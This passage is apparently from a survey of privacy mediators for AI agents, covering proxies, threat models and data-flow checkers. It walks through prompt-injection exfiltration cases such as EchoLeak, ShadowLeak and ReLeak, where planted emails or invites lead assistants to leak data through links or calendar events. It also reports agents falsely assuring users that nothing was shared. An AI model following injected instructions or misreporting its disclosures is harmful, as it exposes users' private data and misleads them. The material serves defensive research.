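Son's system shows how hard it is to establish complete coverage. He wrote an experimental operating system with the gateway in its kernel, the most privileged part, and at first claimed that all 123 paths from agents to the system passed through the check. After the test was rebuilt, he replaced that claim with a list of 59 paths. Of these, 43 pass through a check, ten only read information or touch nothing that the gateway protects, and six reach protected resources unchecked. Son designed this system alone and from scratch around the gateway, whereas someone adding a gateway to an ordinary laptop has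 far more paths to find.

Publishing such a list is good practice, and a few other projects do something similar. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lists the routes an installer must check, including file operations, shell commands, alternative network clients, memory and package installation, and offers no guarantee for any route left open. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a guard for multi-agent systems, reports that its AgentLeak tests cover four of the benchmark's seven channels, leaving out shared memory, logs and generated files.

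A browser adapter intercepts requests as the browser sends them. It can match form fields to the site that will receive them. Yang and colleagues' version replaces private content but leaves the recipient unchanged. *SPIDES* (2026) also tracks which data has entered the agent's context, and lets an action send data only to sites authorized to receive it.

An agent can reveal private information through its choice of page, which leaves an adapter nothing to remove. In a scenario from *AgentTell* (2026), a website offered a separate help guide for each subscription plan. Claude opened the Premium guide and then assured the user that it had not shared the plan's name with the site, but the site's log recorded the visit, which revealed the plan. Agents gave such false assurances in 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions that leaked. An adapter can read the guide's address, but the address is the same for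 every visitor and contains no personal data. To recognize the leak, the adapter would have to link the agent's choice of page to private information. Even then, it could only block the visit or hide the choice by opening the other guides as well.

### On the network

A network proxy is the hardest of the five to avoid, because the operating system can force traffic through it. *Stop Means Stop* describes a setup where the kernel gives a tool's process no network route except through the proxy. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, the kernel blocks its connection instead of letting it bypass the proxy. This covers all of the process's network traffic, but not files or memory it shares with other programs. For example, if the tool saves a secret in a folder that a cloud-storage program syncs, that program would upload the secret without going through the proxy.

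Joos and Pradel explain that monitoring at the level of the operating system provides little context, because a network request appears there only as a connection to a numerical address and a port. Installing a software package looks the same as sending a stolen password to an attacker, and encryption hides the contents of both. AgentBouncer therefore blocks all direct connections and sends web traffic through a proxy that decrypts it, which exposes the full web address and the body of each request. For connections that don't use web protocols, it can check only the destination and port. It doesn't check the agent's requests to the model, because Joos and Pradel trust the model's provider and run the agent itself outside the monitored environment.

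Pipelock is an open-source proxy for agents. Help Net Security's *Pipelock* describes the tool's central idea as separating access to secrets from access to the network. The agent's process holds secrets such as passwords and access keys but has no direct network access, while the proxy has network access but holds none of the secrets. A web page might trick the agent into sending a key to an attacker, but the request would still have to pass through the proxy. "Most agent-security tools still need the agent to cooperate," says its developer, Joshua Waldrep, and a manipulated agent may stop cooperating.

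Pipelock scans each request in 11 layers. Some check the destination, for example against a list of blocked domains. Others look for suspiciously random strings in the web address, which can indicate hidden data, or limit how much data may go to any one domain. The content scan decodes common encodings, then compares the request with 48 patterns for access keys, financial account numbers and similar secrets. It uses checksums to avoid mistaking an arbitrary number for a bank card number. Pipelock also scans responses for 25 patterns typical of prompt injection.

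Pipelock fails closed, meaning that it blocks a message if a check times out or if the message is too large, can't be parsed or has compressed contents that the proxy can't open. Proxies of this kind largely have to do this, because otherwise anyone could get a secret past them by putting it in a format they can't read. The drawback is that Pipelock also blocks harmless uploads in unusual formats.

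Pipelock is much better suited to protecting credentials than other private information. An access key has a recognizable form and rarely belongs in a message to a stranger, but the hospital's name in the weather query would match none of the 48 patterns. Whoever installs Pipelock also has to configure the container or operating system so that the agent has no other network connection. Otherwise, the proxy scans only the traffic that the agent routes through it.

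Two other designs reduce the number of routes that need watching. In Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues' *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), a connector holds the credentials for important actions, so an agent that bypasses the gate can't log in to the payment system. This doesn't stop an agent from sending data to destinations that accept anonymous requests, such as a search engine. *L3M* (2026) splits the agent in two. One part can read a private project but has no network access, and it mails questions to a public researcher that has network access but can't read the project. Secrets can then leave only through the mail, provided that the two parts share no files and that nobody can infer information from the length, number or timing of the messages.

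### What companies use

GitHub combines several of these positions in Agentic Workflows, a service that runs coding agents on software projects. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent runs in a container and, unlike an agent behind Pipelock, is meant to hold no secrets. A firewall limits which websites it can reach, an MCP gateway holds the credentials for tools, and another proxy holds those for the model. The agent can't publish anything directly, so it queues its proposed changes. After it finishes, fixed checks limit their type and number, moderate their content and remove secrets. GitHub's account is about protecting credentials and preventing unwanted changes. It describes the model proxy as a place to store tokens and log requests, and doesn't mention reducing the private content of prompts.

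*Protect sensitive data from AI agents with a redaction proxy* describes Pookie, an internal proxy built by the French cloud company OVHcloud. Pookie replaces passwords, server names, email addresses and similar values with placeholders before a prompt goes to the AI provider, and restores them in the reply. It blocks any message it can't check. It doesn't yet recognize personal names or postal addresses, and it can miss a password made of ordinary words. Its design also treats the AI tool that sends the prompts as trusted, so it offers no protection against an agent that sends data by another route.

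Commercial products can increasingly be installed in more than one place. According to Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP*, Bedrock Data's Agent DLP (data loss prevention) can run as a hook in Claude Code or Codex, at a gateway, or in the platform that hosts the agent. It infers the purpose of a task, compares the agent's actions with that purpose and the company's policy, and alerts staff, masks data or blocks the action. These are the vendor's claims, and the announcement includes no error rates.

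The record of older data loss prevention (DLP) software is a reason for some caution. The Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (October 2026) surveyed 433 IT and security professionals. Among those whose organizations had lost data, only 16% said the software had blocked their most significant incident before data left. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* describes the 16% as a share of "reported detections" and adds that just over a third of incidents were discovered after the data had left.

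The survey covers data loss prevention across email, cloud storage and AI tools, and does not measure mediators for agents. The 16% probably understates how often blocking works, since a leak that the software stops is less likely to become an organization's most significant incident. The survey's sponsor, Jazz, sells a rival to rule-based products and benefits if they look bad. More relevant to coverage, only 29% of respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data their organization had sent to generative AI tools.

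## Whom does it protect against, and whom does it trust?

Even a mediator that no message can bypass protects only against the misuse its designers had in mind. Security researchers describe that misuse in a threat model, which states who the adversary is, what the adversary wants and can do, and which components the designers assume will work as intended. Two mediators that are both designed to keep private data from leaking can have very different threat models.

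### Over-sharing without an adversary

ToolMinimize mainly protects against ordinary over-sharing, as in the weather query that named a cancer hospital. Nobody has attacked the agent in these cases, so the mediator only has to detect information the tool doesn't need, not deception. Li and Xu rank over-sharing above the other threats they list because it can happen in any tool call and the user never sees it.

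The mildest adversary in this literature is a company that does exactly what the agent asks but keeps the request and analyzes it. Researchers call such a party honest-but-curious, or semi-honest. For example, a weather service of this kind returns the right forecast, then adds the query to a profile of the user or sells it. It gets information only by reading what it receives, and any harm comes later, from whoever holds the data. Li and Xu also consider people who can read the traffic in transit, such as the operator of a corporate proxy that decrypts it.

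No mediator can detect a recipient that keeps the data it is sent. A weather service that stores every query looks the same from outside as one that deletes them, so the only defense is to send less. But this recipient doesn't try to fool the mediator, which makes it the easiest adversary to design for.

ToolMinimize's protection extends slightly beyond operators who are just curious. It uses each tool's schema to decide which fields the tool needs, so an operator who wanted more data could mark every field as necessary. ToolMinimize flags such schemas as suspicious, but an operator who left a single field unmarked would apparently escape the flag.

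### The model's provider

*PRIVSCOPE* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in which a small model on the user's device handles most of the work and sends harder subtasks to a larger model in the cloud. It treats the cloud model's provider as honest-but-curious, meaning that the provider carries out each subtask faithfully but can read the whole request.

The running example is a search for a dentist. The cloud model needs a rough location and the type of care. The software on the device might also send the user's exact address, insurance number, calendar and past visits, simply because it has them. A provider that collected such requests could profile the user or infer traits that don't appear in any single request.

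Seeam and colleagues don't count what the task itself reveals, since a provider asked to find a dentist inevitably learns that someone needs one. This hardly matters for a dentist, but if the agent is looking for an addiction clinic, that information may be the most sensitive part of the request.

"Honest-but-curious" may also overstate how trustworthy some providers are. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. The prompts contained unique decoy web addresses and decoy login credentials for Amazon's cloud that nobody had a legitimate reason to use. According to BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, outsiders opened the addresses and used the credentials. Dragos found evidence that providers had been broken into, that companies in online marketplaces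 for AI models had read customers' prompts without authorization, and that data had been handled poorly. The experiment shows that prompts can reach strangers, but not how likely this is with any particular provider.

A mediator that withholds data gives much the same protection whether the provider is curious or has been hacked, because the provider can't analyze or leak an insurance number it never received.

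### Recipients that pool what they know

Several recipients may each hold harmless information that becomes sensitive when combined. A hotel site's records show that a guest stays in the same neighborhood every third week, a taxi app's records show that someone rides from that hotel to a hospital, and an airline's records include the traveler's name. If all three sell their records to the same data broker, the broker can work out who is having regular treatment.

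Li and Xu include this adversary as the "multi-tool aggregator," which connects data from different tool calls in one session. Trimming each call leaves less to connect. In 13 test scenarios with several calls each, ToolMinimize cut the number of private items that could link one call to another from 17 to 5. But it judges every call separately, so it wouldn't detect a fifth call that is harmless alone but reveals something private when combined with the first four.

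Xie and Li assume a much stronger adversary for OCELOT. This adversary controls some recipients, reads what the agent sends to others, and can combine all of this with any public information. It has unlimited computing power and tries to guess a particular secret, such as the user's date of birth, with more than a set probability of success. Xie and Li concede that no defense can provably limit what such an adversary infers. They prove only that OCELOT's own running total of estimated leakage never exceeds a fixed budget, and they test separately whether the estimates are high enough.

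OCELOT sorts recipients into three classes:

- "Adversarial" recipients are under an attacker's control. OCELOT also puts any recipient it can't verify here.
- "Semi-trusted" recipients may keep what they get but don't attack.
- A "required service" is one whose identity OCELOT can confirm and which the task can't do without, such as a payment processor.

A recipient's class determines how heavily each disclosure counts. Xie and Li warn that a "required service" isn't necessarily safe, but the adversary in their formal model sees only what goes to the other two classes. An airline that resold its passenger records would fall outside the model, although OCELOT would still have counted the original disclosure against its budget.

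### Someone who asks for another person's data

The adversary can also be a person who asks politely. In a scenario that *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* uses to test FlowSeal, Jane Thompson's assistant has access to Mark Evans's mental health diagnosis. Mark's ex-wife, Emily, wants to learn the diagnosis. She can't open Jane's files or alter the assistant, but she can write to it as often as she likes and adapt her messages to its replies.

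The assistant has a legitimate reason to hold the diagnosis and may share it with some people, but it may tell Emily only if Mark has agreed. FlowSeal's threat model also counts indirect disclosures as leaks, such as confirming or denying Emily's guess, or revealing the diagnosis through an edit to a shared document.

The restaurant in AirGapAgent's tests, which claimed an alien invasion to get a customer's age, is a similar adversary, but it was after the user's own data. Mark isn't the user, and he may not even know that Jane has an assistant. To protect him, FlowSeal has to identify whose record it is handling, using information such as an email's sender or a document's access list. This is a rough guide, because an email from Mark's sister about his diagnosis concerns him, so someone might have to register it by hand.

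### Whoever writes what the agent reads

The author of a web page, an email or a tool's reply can attack an agent without conversing with it, by placing instructions where the agent will read them. Xie and Li assume an adversary who can insert text into anything that comes back to the remote model and can base each new instruction on what has already leaked. Even injected text that doesn't ask for a secret might lead the agent to include more than it should in later messages.

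The software developer Simon Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious content, and a way to send data out. A useful personal assistant often has all three. A privacy mediator leaves the first two in place and tries to control what the agent sends out.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's emails, chats and files, had the full combination. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract confidential data from it by sending an employee a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the case in *EchoLeak*. The email contained instructions to Copilot, worded like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal material, and its answer included a web address with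 confidential details in it. The app contacted that address automatically when it displayed the answer, so the employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's filters against injected instructions and outside links, as well as its list of sites from which the app could load content.

Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak on its servers by May 2025, and the flaw became public on June 11. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Researchers had used it to get data out of a product in everyday use, but Microsoft knew of no attack on customers.

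The data went out in an answer to the user, a path that mediators tend to neglect. ToolMinimize and FlowSeal check tool calls, and PrivScope checks requests to the cloud model. Of the four mediators, only OCELOT checks answers.

### What has happened since EchoLeak

ShadowLeak, which *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes, was another leak of this kind. A crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search an inbox and send what it found to an attacker's site. The attack worked every time in repeated tests. The request went out from OpenAI's servers, so a mediator on the user's laptop could not have intercepted it, and the user's browser and their employer's monitoring software might have no record of it.

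Google has fixed a similar flaw in Gemini. According to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026), an attacker could hide instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read under many companies' settings. Here the data did leave through a tool call, so a mediator that checked who could see the new event might have stopped it.

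In 2026, the security company Varonis found three more ways to extract data from versions of Copilot. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes one in the consumer version. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another in the business version that exposed emails, login codes and company files. Both needed one click from the victim. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported a third, which Microsoft had already patched. The same month, xAI's Grok still leaked users' chats when attacked with a method that researchers had reported in June, according to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026).

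In December 2026, nearly two years after EchoLeak was discovered, Cato AI Labs published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. Again, an email was enough, and the victim didn't have to open it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. Microsoft had stated in its documentation that such code couldn't contact outside servers. It closed the three routes between September 17 and November 15. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, calls ReLeak a campaign to steal data from victims, but Cato knows of no use of the attacks outside its own research.

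Each patch closed particular routes, and researchers then found others. A model that reads instructions and data as one stream of text can still mistake one for the other.

### What the designs take for granted

All four mediators trust the computer they run on. That is reasonable, because malware in control of the machine could read the user's files without the agent. Seeam and colleagues also trust every tool on the device, and FlowSeal assumes that tools do what they claim to do. Joos and Pradel's patch checker, which secretly deleted a file, would break this assumption. Relying on the user's device also assumes that the agent runs there, but Copilot and Deep Research run on their providers' servers, where a customer can't simply add a mediator to the harness.

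Trusting the remote model can mean trusting it to follow the user's wishes, or trusting its provider to keep the data confidential. Xie and Li describe the model as "task-aligned but untrusted" because it works on the user's task, but injected text can make it act against the user's wishes. For confidentiality, OCELOT treats the provider as another recipient with its own trust class. Xie and Li exclude a break-in at the provider from their threat model, but they point out that a model influenced by injected text behaves just like a partly compromised one, so the mediator has to handle such behavior anyway.

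The other three systems make different trust assumptions. PrivScope relies on the cloud model to do its subtask properly but limits what the provider learns. ToolMinimize excludes malicious providers from its threat model, which fits its design, since it never examines the messages they receive. FlowSeal assumes that the agent is not malicious but that people like Emily can manipulate it.

The mediator may also depend on a language model, which reads text that an attacker may have influenced. Xie and Li call the model in OCELOT "honest-but-jailbreakable." They trust that nobody has tampered with it, but they don't trust its labels for a particular message. Ordinary code checks those labels and treats any sensitive passage the model failed to label as the riskiest kind. If an attacker misleads the model, OCELOT usually blocks the message or cuts it too heavily, though some wrong labels get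 past the code.

FlowSeal gives its checking model only the protected records and the proposed message. The model never reads Emily's emails, so she can't give it instructions directly, although she can still influence what the assistant proposes to send. The formal guarantee holds unless the checker wrongly classifies a message as safe. PrivScope's local model decides which details the cloud needs, and a detail stays on the device if the model's answer is malformed or uncertain. Seeam and colleagues don't consider attacks on that model. ToolMinimize's basic version uses fixed patterns and rules. An attacker's instructions can't change them, but the rules detect only what Li and Xu anticipated.

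A mediator's model can become another recipient of the data. In ToolMinimize's optional check, GPT-4o judges whether each private detail is necessary, so OpenAI receives the details even if the tool never does. FlowSeal's checker reads the full text of the relevant records, so it matters who hosts the checker. OCELOT and PrivScope avoid the problem by running their models locally, but local hardware varies widely. PrivScope ran on a MacBook with 16 GB of memory, while Xie and Li's tests used an A100, a data-center processor.

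### Four meanings of "protects privacy"

| | OCELOT | PrivScope | ToolMinimize | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Recipients that keep or pool data; authors of injected instructions | The cloud model's provider | Tool operators, people who can read the traffic, companies that combine data from several tools | A person who asks for someone else's data |
| Trusted parts | Device, harness, rules and checking code; its own model's weights but not that model's output | Device, local model, local tools, encrypted connection | User, model provider, harness | Tools, checking code, ownership labels; the agent's intentions but not its judgment |
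| Channels covered | Requests to the remote model, outgoing calls, incoming data; memory on a separate account; answers audited only | Requests to the cloud model | Tool calls, with some tests of messages between agents | All tool calls: scans what comes in, checks what goes out |
| Declared exclusions | Compromised user, harness or provider; physical side channels; attempts to overload the mediator; guesses from public facts alone | Prompt injection, attacks on the local model, compromised devices, malicious local tools, data sent to other third parties | Prompt injection, malicious model providers, hostile users, memorized training data | Prompt injection, compromised tools or infrastructure, analysis of traffic patterns |

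Suppose an agent books a patient's appointment with an oncologist. PrivScope would keep the patient's insurance number out of the request to the cloud model, but it wouldn't check what the booking site receives. ToolMinimize would trim the data sent to the booking site, but the model's provider might already have all of it. If a colleague asked where the patient was on Thursday, FlowSeal is the system designed to keep the agent from answering without the patient's consent.

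OCELOT protects against the most threats in this example, including any instructions hidden on the clinic's website. But Xie and Li define the protected secret as something the user holds. OCELOT would protect a relative's diagnosis in the user's mailbox only if its rules list that kind of information.

PrivScope, ToolMinimize and FlowSeal all exclude prompt injection, the method behind EchoLeak. Li and Xu leave it to specialized systems. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* points to progress in the models themselves, citing OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against such attacks one-sixth as often as a model from four months earlier. But an attacker who can keep sending emails may need the model to fail only once.

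When designers exclude a threat, they make no claim about it, but the mediator may still help against it. Injected text can't make a cloud model reveal an address that PrivScope never sent. ToolMinimize would remove the hospital's name from a weather query even if an attacker had caused the model to put it there. However, Li and Xu's bound on missed data doesn't cover deliberately disguised details. FlowSeal checks every outgoing tool call regardless of what the model has read, so it might also stop some injected instructions.

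A mediator cannot rule out hidden signalling by inspecting content, because a harmless-looking message may carry a meaning that only its sender and recipient know.

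## How does it judge whether a message may be sent?

Most over-shared details appear in the message in plain words, like the hospital's name in the weather query. To stop them, software has to recognize that a detail is private and then determine whether this recipient should get it anyway. Existing methods differ mainly in how much information they use beyond the text of the message.

### Recognizing private details

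Pattern matching uses the least context. A developer writes a regular expression that describes the form of a string, such as three, two and four digits separated by hyphens for a US Social Security number. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a proxy that applies a list of such expressions to a user's prompt in a fixed order. Its credit card pattern matches any 16-digit number, so the proxy also runs the Luhn test, a checksum that every valid card number passes and about nine in ten random numbers fail.

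Patterns work very well for data with a fixed form. *Hardening x402* (2026) tested filters for x402, a protocol through which agents pay for web services. Regular expressions found nearly all email addresses, bank account numbers, card numbers and Social Security numbers, with no false alarms. They found no personal names, because no expression can list them all. Named-entity recognition, in which a statistical model picks out names from the surrounding grammar, found 55% of them. It can spot the name in "Medical records for John Smith" but tends to miss a name in a web address, which has no grammar.

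The hospital is harder still, because software can recognize "Memorial Sloan Kettering" as an organization without connecting it to cancer. ToolMinimize has a list of sensitive facilities for such cases, along with rules such as one that treats "bankruptcy attorney" as financial information. In tests on 60 scenarios, Li and Xu found that the stage containing these rules added only four detections to the 460 simpler methods had already made. Either the scenarios contained few such hints or the rules missed most of them. ToolMinimize also wrongly flagged private data in four of 20 harmless requests and altered two.

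A mediator has to consider who will receive private information as well as detect it, since the airline needs the traveler's date of birth but the search broker doesn't. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* separates sensitivity from authorization. Its filter, RECONS, detects a private value, looks up whether the receiving agent may have it, and alters it only if not. RECONS preserved 94.1% of the permitted disclosures, while a filter that removed every detected value preserved 20.5%. RECONS let through 29% of forbidden disclosures and the other filter 28%. Missed detections accounted for 95.5% of those that got past RECONS. But the test supplied the access rules in advance, whereas most mediators have to work out who may receive what.

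ToolMinimize bases its judgment partly on the tool's schema. A developer can mark the minimum information a tool needs, such as a city for a weather service. Without such marks, ToolMinimize treats required fields as necessary and optional ones as unnecessary. This doesn't work for email, because the body is a required field, so everything written in it counts as necessary. Li and Xu's optional GPT-4o check addresses this problem, and it removed remarks such as "recent job loss" from emails that didn't need them.

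### PrivacyChecker: judging each flow separately

A model can identify information as private when asked and still send it. In *Privacy in Action*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) questioned GPT-4o about scenarios from PrivacyLens, and it correctly identified the private information 98% of the time. When it acted as an agent in the same scenarios, with a prompt that stressed discretion, it leaked private details in 33% of them. Its written reasoning in those cases rarely mentioned privacy (one example reads, "All information is relevant, I'm gonna draft an email now").

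PrivacyChecker, the method Wang and colleagues propose, makes the model state its privacy judgments before it writes the message. A single prompt takes it through these steps:

1. List every flow of information that the task might involve, giving the five parameters of contextual integrity for each. Facts of different kinds, or about different people, go into separate flows.
2. For each flow, decide whether the task needs it and, if so, whether sharing it with this recipient is acceptable. The answer is a plain yes or no.
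3. Write the message without quoting or paraphrasing anything marked "no." A general summary may take its place.

An optional guideline can add rules from a law, an employer or the user. Wang and colleagues tested one that draws on US privacy law and requires the model to generalize any detail it is unsure about.

In the prompt's example, a user wants to reply to a colleague, Maria, about a quarterly report and a medical appointment. The sales figures and the time of a meeting about the report get a "yes." The details of the medical appointment get a "no," although the user had asked to write about the appointment. The reply could still mention an appointment in general terms.

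The prompt can go into the agent's standing instructions, the description of a tool such as Gmail, or a separate checking tool. The checking tool is closest to a mediator. It receives the draft and a record of what the agent has done, and the agent must revise the draft until it passes. However, the agent runs this check only because its instructions require it. Wang and colleagues describe nothing that would stop an agent from skipping the check and calling Gmail's send function directly.

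On the 493 PrivacyLens cases, PrivacyChecker cut leaks from 33.1% to 8.3% with GPT-4o and from 36.1% to 7.3% with DeepSeek-R1. Of the eight models tested, only DeepSeek-R1 had a reduction of more than 75%, although Wang and colleagues claim that figure "across diverse LLMs." The smallest reduction was 39%, for a version of Qwen3-8B, which still leaked in 24.2% of cases. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell slightly, from 2.69 to 2.45 on a scale from 0 to 3. In a later test by Yang and colleagues with another model, PrivacyChecker roughly halved leaks.

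Wang and colleagues examined all 36 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 still leaked. In 18, the model had listed the sensitive flow but judged it acceptable. In 11, it had correctly judged the flow unacceptable but disclosed the information anyway. It had overlooked the flow in only three, and the remaining four were due to unreliable scoring. Similarly, in a separate experiment, GPT-4o still leaked in 4.3% of cases when the prompt identified the sensitive flow and explicitly ordered the model not to share it. A mediator that can hold a message would help because it could compare the finished draft with the list of forbidden flows instead of relying on the model to follow its own judgment.

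Wang and colleagues also built a live version, in which agents search real Gmail and Notion accounts containing invented data. They ran 150 cases with OpenAI's o3 model, first with one agent and then with two agents writing to each other.

| Live test | Privacy prompt only | Check in tool description | Check in standing instructions | Separate checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 26.3% | 8.7% | 8.0% | 5.3% |
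| Two agents | 24.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 8.7% |

The separate tool did best in one setting and worst in the other, but the largest gap between positions is about five cases, which is too small to tell which is best. With the privacy prompt alone, leaks were more common than in the static test (17.4%). Live searches often failed or returned irrelevant material. In one case, an agent answering a possible business partner found a confidential strategy document but missed the public presentation it was supposed to use.

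Microsoft reports that in longer workflows, with three tools instead of two, the check reduced leaks only from 28.6% to 16.7%, though there were just 36 such cases. Wang and colleagues found that failures often came from flows the model had missed or described ambiguously. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) notes that such checks can be costly or tied to particular software when they cover an agent's whole record, and it tests lighter detectors instead.

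### AudAgent: comparing behavior with a written policy

PrivacyChecker relies mostly on the model to judge what is appropriate. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2026) instead converts a company's privacy policy into rules that ordinary code can check. Each rule has five parts: a type of data, how the company may collect it, for what purpose, to whom it may disclose it, and how long it may keep it.

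Because a language model can misread a policy, four models extract the rules independently, and AudAgent keeps those that at least three agree on. If each of $M$ models is right with probability $\alpha$, and $m$ of them include a rule, the probability that the rule belongs in the policy is

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^{2m-M}\right)^{-1}$$

The exponent is the number of votes for the rule minus the number against it. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and three of four votes in favor, the probability is about 0.94. The formula assumes that the models make errors independently, which Zheng and colleagues admit is an idealization, since models share training data.

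AudAgent uses Microsoft's detector Presidio to scan the agent's messages for private data while the agent works. It records where each item came from, who receives it and how much time has passed. A hierarchy of terms connects an "email address" in a message to "contact information" in the policy. A small state machine for each type of data then tracks the item from collection to use to disclosure. If a step breaks a rule, or if no rule covers the data, AudAgent reports a violation and can also block the action.

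In one demonstration of AudAgent, a user asks an agent to look up a friend, Bob, and save a fuller contact profile. The model provider's policy permits the agent to process Bob's email address, but the user has added a rule against disclosing personal addresses to outside tools. When the agent puts the address into a web search, AudAgent flags it. The checks added 0.12 to 0.51 seconds to this task, after a startup of nearly four seconds.

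Zheng and colleagues also asked four agents to handle the user's Social Security number. All four refused to enter it into a tool labelled as web search. When the same tool was labelled as a file-saving tool, the Claude and Gemini agents entered the number, the DeepSeek agent asked for confirmation, and only the GPT-4o agent refused. None of the four providers' privacy policies explicitly protected these numbers, so AudAgent has a built-in rule that prohibits agents from collecting or disclosing them. Taken literally, the rule would also stop an agent from filling in the user's tax return.

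AudAgent's main technical weakness is detection. It found 75% of private items in one test set and 52% in another, and it can't apply a rule to an item it has missed. Its test of purpose is also weak, because it counts data as relevant if the data later appears in the task, including in a tool call. Even if Presidio recognized the hospital's name in the weather query as private, AudAgent would count the name as relevant because it appears in the query. AudAgent can find breaches of a company's stated policy, but a policy can permit far more sharing than a task needs.

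### GuardianAgentFlow: applying the stricter decision

GuardianAgentFlow, which Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, combines the user's instructions with the destination's privacy policy. It holds an outgoing web request, then allows it unchanged, transforms it by removing private details, or denies it.

Two model calls contribute to the decision. One reads only the user's instruction and looks for restrictions, and it must quote the words that impose them. Ordinary code verifies the quotation and applies some explicit rules for refusals. The other call, which Yang and colleagues name the Policy Agent, reads the request, the task and up to eight relevant passages from the destination's privacy policy. If $b^u$ is the decision based on the user's restrictions and $b^p$ is the Policy Agent's, the final decision is the stricter one:

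$$d = \max(b^u, b^p), \qquad \text{allow} < \text{transform} < \text{deny}$$

The Policy Agent also draws up a list of information to protect and a list of information the task requires. Anything the user wants to omit goes onto the first list and comes off the second. The model that rewrites the message and the model that checks the result both receive these lists, so they apply the same criteria.

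Suppose a user writes to a company about a bill and includes a phone number. If the user's instruction is "send it without my number," $b^u$ is "transform." The mediator adds the number to the protected list, even if the Policy Agent judged that the company needed it to call back, and sends the billing question without it. If the instruction is "do not send this," $b^u$ is "deny" and the mediator sends nothing, even though removing the number would have made the message harmless. A filter that reads only the message can't distinguish these cases, because the message is the same in both.

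In practice, people word such instructions less clearly. "Do not send my private details," for example, can mean either withholding the message or removing the details before sending it. Yang and colleagues wrote 200 requests that were meant to be withheld and had another model rephrase the instructions. Human reviewers read only 113 of them as "do not send" and 67 as permission to send a cleaned-up version, with no clear majority on the other 20.

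Enforcement also has a gap when the agent, rather than the user, wrote the message. The code enforces a ban on sending anything either way, but it directly enforces "without my number" only for messages the user wrote. For an agent's draft, the Policy Agent must notice the restriction and add the number to the protected list. Yang and colleagues introduced the distinction so that the system would apply omissions correctly to each kind of message, but as a result, agent-written messages, the most common case for a mediator, depend on a model's interpretation of the restriction.

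When the decision is "transform," one model rewrites the message and another, the Judger, checks the draft for remaining protected information. The Judger must quote the words that disclose it. Code discards any finding whose quotation doesn't occur in the draft or doesn't match a protected item. The confirmed findings go back to the rewriter, for up to three rounds. If protected information still remains, code can delete the phrase directly, and the Judger checks the message again. The message goes out only if the last check ran properly, its score for remaining disclosure is below 0.6, and a separate scan finds no protected strings. Otherwise, GuardianAgentFlow blocks it.

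In one test case, the second round removes a protected detail that the first only made vaguer. A lawyer asks an agent to answer a message from their father asking how their day is going. The draft mentions a court appearance the next day, which is on the protected list. The first rewrite calls it an "appointment scheduled for tomorrow." The Judger quotes that phrase, and the second rewrite leaves it out but still tells the father that the day is going well and has been busy.

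For their main test, Yang and colleagues combined privacy policies from 30 websites with 600 invented requests. Human reviewers agreed on the meaning of 579 requests, of which 202 could go out unchanged, 264 needed something removed and 113 should not go out. The system succeeded on a request if it took the right action and, when it sent a message, removed the listed private details and kept the required phrases.

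| Method | Remove and send | Do not send | All 579 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 0.0% | 8.0% | 36.5% |
| Model reading the full policy | 30.8% | 91.7% | 66.8% |
| One model call for everything | 82.3% | 82.3% | 88.5% |
| GuardianAgentFlow | 92.8% | 99.1% | 96.5% |

Every method handled the harmless requests perfectly. The comparison with the full-policy model is somewhat unfair, because that model saw only a masked preview of the message when it decided. The single call saw the same content as GuardianAgentFlow's Policy Agent, so the fairest estimate of what the extra steps add is eight percentage points. With a much smaller model in every role, the advantage grew to 20 points (87.3% versus 67.2%).

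Removing any one component made little difference. Success fell to 93.6% without the user's restrictions in the final decision, to 93.6% without the Judger, to 94.2% without the destination's policy, and to 96.1% without the shared list. The list mattered more on PrivacyLens. Removing it lowered the share of actions that were both helpful and free of leaks from 66.4% to 59.4%, because the checker then applied a broader standard and removed useful information. In form-filling tasks from another benchmark, AgentDAM, GuardianAgentFlow cut leaks from 18.6% to 8.6% of cases, and agents completed slightly more tasks.

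Checking a request on a data-center processor added a median delay of 2.3 seconds when it went out unchanged, 2.7 seconds when it was refused and 4.7 seconds when it was rewritten. The slowest 5% of requests took more than seven seconds. At the overall median of 2.7 seconds, an agent that makes 5 to 20 tool calls would wait an extra 14 to 54 seconds. ToolMinimize's rules take about two milliseconds per call, but they check much less.

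### Who sets the norms?

Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Conductor* that contextual integrity compares an information flow with a norm but doesn't supply the norm. HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, limits who may see a patient's record but doesn't specify which nurse in a clinic should see it. They argue that an accountable person or body must decide this, not a language model.

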